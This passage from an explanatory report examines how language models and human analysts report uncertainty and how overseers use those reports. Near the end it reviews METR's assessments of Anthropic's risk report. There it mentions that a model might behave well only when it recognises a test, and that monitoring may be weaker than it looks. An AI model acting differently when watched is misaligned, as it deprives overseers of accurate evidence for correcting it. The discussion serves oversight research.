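| Probability intervals | Almost flat | Falls along with the errors |
| Credal set | Almost flat | Falls |
| Possibility | Rises somewhat, then levels off | Falls |

The intervals narrowed when evidence arrived and did not change with randomness that evidence could not remove, which is how a report of ignorance should behave. The single figure failed because it changed with the randomness and barely with the evidence.

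This is the study's strongest support for intervals, but it concerns evidence visible in the prompt. A model that gave narrower intervals after longer lists of examples would also pass. System B's ignorance comes from what was missing from its training data, and a language model cannot look through that data and count examples.

### Spotting wrong answers

Yang and colleagues then used ordinary questions to test whether the reports could identify a model's mistakes. The table shows AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The questions each have only one correct answer and come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the unambiguous parts of MAQA and AmbigQA, two sets of open-ended questions. "Top four" means asking for the four best answers with a confidence figure for each, then using only the figure for the best.

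| Report | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Top four | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Intervals | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Credal set | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
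| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

Intervals clearly helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.733 to 0.786. With GPT-5, the rise from 0.859 to 0.862 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-5's intervals also did slightly worse than the single figure on AmbigQA and worse than the top-four prompt on MMLU-Pro. The credal set was the best method for GPT-5 on all three datasets, but it needs five responses per question, and it was the worst of the five methods for Gemini on AmbigQA.

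Even a large improvement would not prove that an interval measures ignorance. Suppose a model answers [40%, 60%] whenever it would otherwise say 50%, and [94%, 96%] whenever it would otherwise say 95%. The widths would predict mistakes well, because answers at 50% are wrong more often than answers at 95%. But they would add no information to the single figures, and A and B would both get [40%, 60%].

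Yang and colleagues also made a comparison that comes closer to what an overseer needs. For each question, they took a reference distribution based on how often each answer appears alongside the question in a large collection of text, then measured how far the model's answers departed from it. The intervals tracked this gap better than single confidence figures did. However, the gap measures how wrong the model's answers are, and a model trained on a lot of misleading text could have a large gap despite having plenty of evidence.

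The betting prices detected ambiguous questions better than the other methods tested. When a question might be both ambiguous and beyond the model's knowledge, Yang and colleagues multiply the two scores. The product predicts mistakes better than the rival methods do, but an overseer who saw only the product would again not know whether to reword the question or look for evidence.

They also checked whether the intervals fit the model's choices. On AmbigQA, a model usually chose the answer with the highest lower probability, following the maximin rule, which matched the choices better than the alternatives they tried. The intervals are therefore not arbitrary, but a model's choices can agree with its statements without either reflecting the available evidence.

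### Credal language models

Researchers can also build the interval from several versions of a model instead of asking the model for it. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five adapters for one language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They train each adapter on a resampled version of the same data, with different training settings. The lowest and highest probabilities that the five versions give an answer become its lower and upper probabilities.

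The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it cannot exclude. If the adapters' estimates of the chance of an outage range from 55% to 80%, "no outage" has a probability of at most 45%, so the system commits to "outage". If the range is 45% to 80%, "no outage" could be as likely as 55%, so the system returns both answers.

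The returned set does not separate A from B. It would be {outage, no outage} whether all five adapters gave 50% or their estimates ranged from 0 to 100%. If all five gave 51%, the system would commit to "outage". A commitment shows that the adapters agree on the best answer but not how probable that answer is, so the overseer also needs to see the intervals.

For open-ended questions, the program lists the most likely answers and groups them by meaning. It then adds the total probability of the answers it did not list to the upper probability of every group. This is cautious, because any unlisted answer might have belonged to any group.

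Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with seven to nine billion weights each. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed in 73% to 91% of cases and was right in 89% to 98% of those. To test how it reacts to bad evidence, they replaced the passage that a question was about with an unrelated one. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the commitment rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%, as an overseer would want.

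Much of the method's advantage over semantic entropy comes from having several adapters, regardless of how the program combines them. The table gives AUROC on CoQA for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Score | Detecting the model's mistakes | Detecting a replaced passage |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the adapters' average | 0.806 | 0.830 |
| Mutual information among the adapters | 0.723 | 0.854 |
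| Credal lower probability | 0.844 | 0.873 |

With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, mutual information was better than the credal score at detecting replaced passages.

The adapters share a base model and nearly all of its training, so they can agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Manchingal and colleagues gave them harmful requests as well as ordinary instructions. The Gemma system committed to an answer for 97% of the harmful requests, compared with 38% of the ordinary ones. Its answers to the harmful requests were refusals, which safety training had taught every adapter to give. A false claim that appeared often in the base model's training data could also make all the adapters agree.

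Using models from different developers would remove some shared causes. *CoE* (2026) applies the entropy split to the answers of several models, counting the average semantic entropy within each model as aleatoric and the differences between models as epistemic. But different developers train on much of the same public text, so agreement may still come from a single source. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one model is wrong or the question is ambiguous, though the split cannot distinguish between the two. If one model always took *The Office* to mean the British series and another the American one, and each gave the right date for its series, the measure would show 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no ambiguity.

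In the letter-shifting task, Yang and colleagues found that the range of three OpenAI models' probabilities for an answer predicted its correctness better than their average did. But when all three probabilities are near zero, their range must also be small, so the range may partly have reflected how high the probabilities were rather than the models' ignorance.

### Words such as "likely"

Language models often express uncertainty in words, which they interpret much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others.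 The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

A model can interpret a word the way people do but use it differently in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, recorded which expressions a model used in its answers and whether those answers were right. They then fitted a value to each expression to best predict whether the answers were right. The table compares the values for OpenAI's GPT-4o on science questions with people's interpretations.

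| Expression | GPT-4o, fitted to correctness | People |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

By these figures, an answer from GPT-4o that began "I think" was slightly more trustworthy than one it called "almost certain", and "very likely" signalled an unreliable answer. The exact values are uncertain because Duan and colleagues fitted them on 300 questions per dataset, and they acknowledge that values for rare expressions are unstable. The 0 for "likely" may come from a few wrong answers.

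If a model used each expression of uncertainty consistently, an overseer could interpret even unusual meanings with a conversion table for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and counting how many did not contradict it. For each expression, they averaged this confidence over one set of questions and used the average to predict the confidence behind the same expression on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A conversion table built from medical questions could therefore be badly wrong for software questions.

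The order of the expressions seemed more stable, but this depended largely on Liu and Cohan's choice to count the absence of any hedge as one of the expressions. With it included, the rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. These two models reliably distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences but did not reliably distinguish one hedge from another.

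The internal measure in this test is agreement among sampled responses, so even a perfectly consistent vocabulary would not separate ignorance from risk. If A and B were language models that each predicted an outage in half of their sampled responses, and their wording faithfully reflected that measure, both would use the same hedge.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people hedge to be polite, to show deference and to avoid blame, as well as to report uncertainty. Language models learn from text that contains hedges of all these kinds.

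### Hedging, abstaining and scoring

A model may also seem more or less certain depending on how someone asks. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The evidence does not settle this, so, depending on the instructions, the model should say that the pencil "might" be there, answer "I don't know" or give a low confidence score.

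The table shows how often the model expressed certainty about puzzles with no certain answer. It also shows what happened when the researchers tripled the strength of 20 internal features, recurring patterns of activation that they had linked to uncertain wording.

| Form of the report | False certainty | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | About 94% (32 of 34) |
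| "I don't know" | 27% | 37% (30 of 82) |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 0.4% (1 of 241) |

Suppressing the same features in puzzles that the model had handled correctly removed all its hedging. The features therefore helped cause both hedging and abstention but had almost no effect on the numerical score. An overseer who chose the score because it looked more precise would have received the least informative of the three signals.

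Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The prompt for the score asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", so the model could correctly give a 5 to mean it was certain that the evidence did not settle the question. The study also covers only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, it shows that a developer should test the exact form of report that overseers will see, because good results for "I don't know" may not carry over to a numerical score.

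### Whether a statement reflects the internal state

A model generates statements about its uncertainty the same way it generates other text, and training shapes that text for many purposes, including scoring well on benchmarks that reward guessing. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which seems to offer a better view of what they do not know. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of those steps matches the model's internal confidence. Another language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The study compared this rating with three estimates of internal confidence: one based on the model's activations, one on the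 probabilities of its next words, and one on how often it wrote something consistent when restarted from the same point.

One study compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning, to isolate the effect of that training. Its figures are for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from activations | Confidence from word probabilities |
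|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The reasoning versions expressed much more hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence rose or fell only slightly. An overseer who read the steps might think the model had discovered serious doubts, when it had mostly learned to write in a hesitant style. Prompting models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference on average.

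The three internal estimates also differed from each other. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from word probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated sampling. QwQ-32B answered 11% of a set of expert questions correctly, and its average confidence on the set was 0.82 when estimated from activations, 0.61 from word probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal level of uncertainty that its words could match. If so, a statement can be meaningfully called "unfaithful" only relative to a particular measurement.

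A developer can test whether an estimate is as resilient as the model implies without choosing among these measurements, by adding to the prompt records of comparable changes and checking how far the estimate moves. If estimates move no further where the model claimed ignorance than where it claimed strong evidence, the claims of ignorance don't describe how its estimates respond to new evidence, whatever the activations show.

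## How overseers read and use reports of ignorance

An accurate report of ignorance is useful only if the overseer understands it and acts on it. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have faced this problem with their own readers for decades. Both professions now tell readers both how likely an uncertain claim is and how good the evidence for it is.

### Likelihood and confidence scales

US intelligence agencies follow *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), a set of analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, follows a guidance note that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010. Both documents assign probability ranges to likelihood words.

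| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

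US intelligence estimates and IPCC reports both express confidence in words rather than numbers. US intelligence estimates rate confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the information and how well other sources corroborate it. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. The IPCC's guidance note warns readers not to interpret these levels as probabilities.

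Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. It also tells analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge. The IPCC normally uses likelihood words only for findings with enough evidence to support a probability, and otherwise gives only a level of confidence.

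Under either standard, System A's report would give an even chance with high confidence. For System B, an intelligence analyst could write that there is a roughly even chance of an outage, and state in a separate sentence that confidence is low. An IPCC author would leave out the likelihood, which is better because B's 50% came from no data. But the IPCC guidance also tells authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so readers may never learn about much of what is poorly known. The low-confidence findings that do appear can matter a great deal. For example, someone planning a sea wall needs both parts of what the IPCC said in 2021 about very high emissions. It put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

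### How readers confuse the two scales

In 2011 US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama later described the discussion as confusing. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser attribute part of the confusion to officials mixing likelihood with confidence. An official who thinks a claim is 80% likely, but distrusts the sources, may say 60%. Listeners can't tell whether the 20-point reduction reflects evidence against the claim or a lack of evidence for it. Misha Duke's *Probability and confidence* (2023) also reports that readers of intelligence assessments confuse likelihood with confidence.

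Friedman and Zeckhauser, like Cheeseman, argue that a decision-maker who must act at once needs only a single best estimate. They think a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates the estimate's resilience. In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), they separate three things that "confidence" can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much the estimate would respond to new information. These don't always go together, as when B's company has no test server. National security professionals who judged hypothetical decisions responded differently to each of the three, which suggests that readers can tell them apart when someone spells out the distinction. If a report says only "low confidence", readers have to guess which of the three the writer meant.

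Likelihood words cause less trouble. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 expressions such as "almost certain" and "unlikely". As a group they ranked the expressions consistently, though earlier research had found considerable variation between individuals. David Budescu and colleagues found in 24 countries that people read the IPCC's likelihood words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They also found that printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the error, but "low confidence" has no comparable number to print beside it.

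### What disclosing uncertainty does to trust

Developers who admit ignorance may lose less of their readers' trust than they fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment or migration, shown alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The experiments bear directly on reports of ignorance because they concerned facts that nobody knew exactly, rather than chance events. They did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

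Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the difference between A and B. They showed more than 2,000 Americans an infographic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19 infection, and varied only what it said about the quality of the evidence. People told the quality was low trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less than people told nothing about quality, and they also thought eye protection was less effective. People told the quality was high responded much like those told nothing.

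The same thing happens with answers from language models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Players saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" almost 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" almost as often. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The hedges came from 2023 models, but the result is about human readers, and it suggests that an overseer would assume B's unqualified 50% was based on evidence.

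### Trials with AI advice

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, showed 50 people without medical training 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them cancerous. Participants judged each lesion, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final judgement. Depending on the group, the answer came with no confidence figure, the network's raw confidence, a calibrated figure, or the calibrated figure expressed as frequencies. A frequency display might show that the system would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

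Only participants who saw frequencies switched to the AI system's answer more often when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001). But no format protected participants from the system's mistakes. The table covers cases where the system was wrong and the participant had initially disagreed with it.

| Format | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence figure | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
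| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequencies | 12 of 21 (57%) |

With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). Cao and colleagues call the switching over-reliance, but it's not clear that switching was a mistake. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% of the time after seeing the advice, while the AI system was right 80% of the time. Someone who always followed the system would have scored higher than the average participant, but would have adopted all its errors. To do better than the system, participants would have needed to know when to overrule it, and its confidence did little to help them decide. In one case, 86% of participants correctly suspected cancer at first, while the system called the lesion benign with a raw confidence of 94%.

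This difficulty affects much of the research. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can show a decision to be flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers would score their choices. Only 10 of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions met this standard. Cao and colleagues' participants initially called 59% of the lesions cancerous. That is far too many if all errors count equally, but it may be sensible for someone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

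Professionals can misread uncertainty displays too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed wards and drew up shift plans. A shaded band around the forecast showed a 95% prediction interval, and a note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants had little trouble identifying the days that needed a change of plan. But when they were asked which days had the most uncertain forecasts of staff absence, on average only 25% of the days they named were correct.

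The band also lowered the planners' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, although they answered the other questions about as well as without it. Lower confidence might be justified, since forecasts a month ahead are uncertain, but people who can't tell which days are uncertain don't know which forecasts to doubt. When the display also included a chart of past forecasts and outcomes, participants found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, compared with 44% without the chart. The chart did not help them find the days with the least uncertain forecasts of care demand.

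Ranges and cautious wording don't always make people more careful. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and predicted earnings. Showing the predictions as ranges increased drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust by making errors more visible. Cautious wording, which described what a driver following the schedule would earn on average, made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it.

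The effect of a hedge also depends on its context. *REL-A.I.*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), used the same kind of trivia game with 50 people per experiment. Players relied on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" less often when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They also relied on the same phrases more often for calculations than for law or philosophy, and the greeting "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3%. An organisation that sets a standard vocabulary for its AI systems therefore can't assume that overseers will read a phrase the same way in every product.

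### When hedges help

A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a human player described a piece and an AI system picked one and reported what it had done. When participants saw only the system's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to those about wrong moves. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

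Those hedges were perfectly placed, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. In another version, the hedges were based on the model's own stated uncertainty, which had an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting wrong moves, where guessing gives 0.5. A system that hedged on 55% of its wrong moves and 45% of its right ones would have about the same AUROC, and a person who rejected every hedged move would reject nearly half the right ones. Participants deferred to these hedges without making better decisions.

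None of these AI trials showed people chance and missing knowledge as separate quantities. The skin-cancer display gave the probability of being right, the hospital's prediction interval combined both kinds of uncertainty, and the drivers' ranges described the spread of earnings. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate the two quantities, but very few trials, even from 2025 and 2026, have tested reporting them separately. The case for showing both to overseers therefore depends mostly on decision theory and on research in other fields.

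### A review of an AI company's risk estimate

A recent dispute over the safety of Anthropic's models shows how a reviewer can separate an estimate from the evidence for it. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the chance that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, but noted that the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

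Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached separate verdicts on the rating and on the argument for it:

- *The estimate.* Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low.
- *The reason.* The models' limited capabilities kept the risk low, more than safeguards or alignment training did.
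- *The support.* Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A label of "low risk, low confidence" would have omitted the second point, which an overseer can use to judge when the estimate will no longer hold. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the next, more capable model loses much of that protection. The review therefore gives some support for continuing to use the models it covered, but little for giving their successors the same rating. It also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests now.

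Anthropic calls severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each stated only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these four may not be. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine more than one of the four arguments at once, and "very unlikely" would then be too strong.

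Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Some examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the support looked stronger to outside readers than to the reviewers.

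Reviews of a second risk show the same separation. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. METR's second *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026) covered the August report. It agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

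In the second case, the public could see the estimate but much less of the evidence for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Stating a level of confidence does not solve this, because readers have to take that on trust too.

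Summaries can also blur the distinction between ignorance and risk. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covered the misalignment review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading includes both the doubts about methodology and the judgment that risk is low, but "affirms" implies much more confidence than a best guess.

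### One report in four formats

In the earlier case, a working change is worth $11,000 and an outage costs $10,000, so approving either system's change at 50% is worth $500. Suppose a run on the test server also costs $500. For B, a successful run would raise the value of approval to $4,000, and an outage would lead the overseer to block the change. The two results are equally likely, so testing first is worth $2,000, or $1,500 after paying for the run, compared with $500 for approving at once. For A, neither result would change the decision, so the run is worth nothing. The overseer should approve A's change without a test and test B's first.

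| Format | System A | System B | Action it supports | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 50% | 50% | Approve both | B's figure comes from data |
| Interval | 49.9% to 50.1% | 0 to 100% | Approve A; test, defer or block B | The true outage rate probably lies in the range |
| Number with resilience | 50%; ten test runs would move this by about 0.1 points on average | 50%; ten test runs would move this by about 23 points on average | Approve A; test B | A is safe because its figure is stable; B's chance is between 27% and 73% |
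| Number with evidence | 50%; 500 of 1,000 comparable changes caused an outage | 50% by default; no comparable changes on record | Approve A; test B, or defer to someone who knows the service | B has no outages on record, so it is safe |

No trial has compared these four formats, so the misreadings are predictions. The first prediction is the best supported, given how people treated silence about quality and plain answers from AI systems. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people also use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, so some overseers may make the opposite mistake and dismiss A's 50% as a sign of ignorance.

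The interval makes the contrast obvious, but it doesn't show whether a test is worth running. A cautious overseer might block every change with a wide interval, including the profitable ones. Resilience bears directly on whether to test, although B's 23 points depend on the choice of prior and assume that the test server is available. If it isn't, the statement of evidence is the most useful of the four, because the overseer can use it to decide what kind of person to ask and to challenge A's figure, for example by pointing out that none of the 1,000 "comparable" changes involved the service in question.

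If there is no server and nobody to ask, the format of the report can't determine what to do about B. A flat prior still favours approval by $500, while a rule that guards against the worst case favours blocking. The company has to choose between these policies in advance, or different overseers will make different choices.

### Ignored warnings, over-deferral and blame

Overseers may learn to ignore reports of ignorance, and sometimes they'll be right to. At the break-even stakes used earlier, a test run is worth $1,667 for an unfamiliar change like B's and $5 for a familiar one like A's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are unfamiliar. One system flags 70 of them, along with 45 of the 900 familiar changes, so 61% of its warnings are about unfamiliar changes and a run on a flagged change is worth about $1,017 on average. A second system flags the same 70 unfamiliar changes but 270 familiar ones,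 so the share falls to 21% and the average value of a run to about $347. If a run costs $500, the overseer should act on the first system's warnings and ignore the second's.

Unreliable reports early on can also do lasting damage. In a longer version of the game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, players had 50 rounds with feedback after each. When five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong, players still scored lower in the later rounds, after the system's wording had become reliable. If an organisation introduces reports of ignorance before testing them, its overseers could pay less attention to the improved version.

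The harm from over-deferral is easier to overlook, because a change that waits for review causes no outage. Passing a decision to a colleague helps only if the colleague has evidence that the system lacks. For the first change to a new service, there may be no such colleague, and the change then waits in a queue while nobody learns anything. This is less likely when a report names a specific test or kind of expert than when it just recommends human review.

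Wide intervals and low-confidence labels also protect whoever issues them. A developer whose system marks every change "insufficient evidence" can point to the warning after any outage, leaving the overseer who approved the change to take the blame. Overseers can protect themselves in turn by blocking or deferring every change. Directive 203 partly guards against such blanket warnings by requiring an explanation of the causes of uncertainty, so a vague label is no longer enough.

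A company can go further by requiring each claim of ignorance to include a single best estimate and a prediction of how far a named test would move it. The company can then check a random sample of these predictions. A system that claimed ignorance about everything would predict a movement of 23 points even for changes like A's, but the tests would move its estimates by about a tenth of a point, provided it updated them on all the evidence it had.
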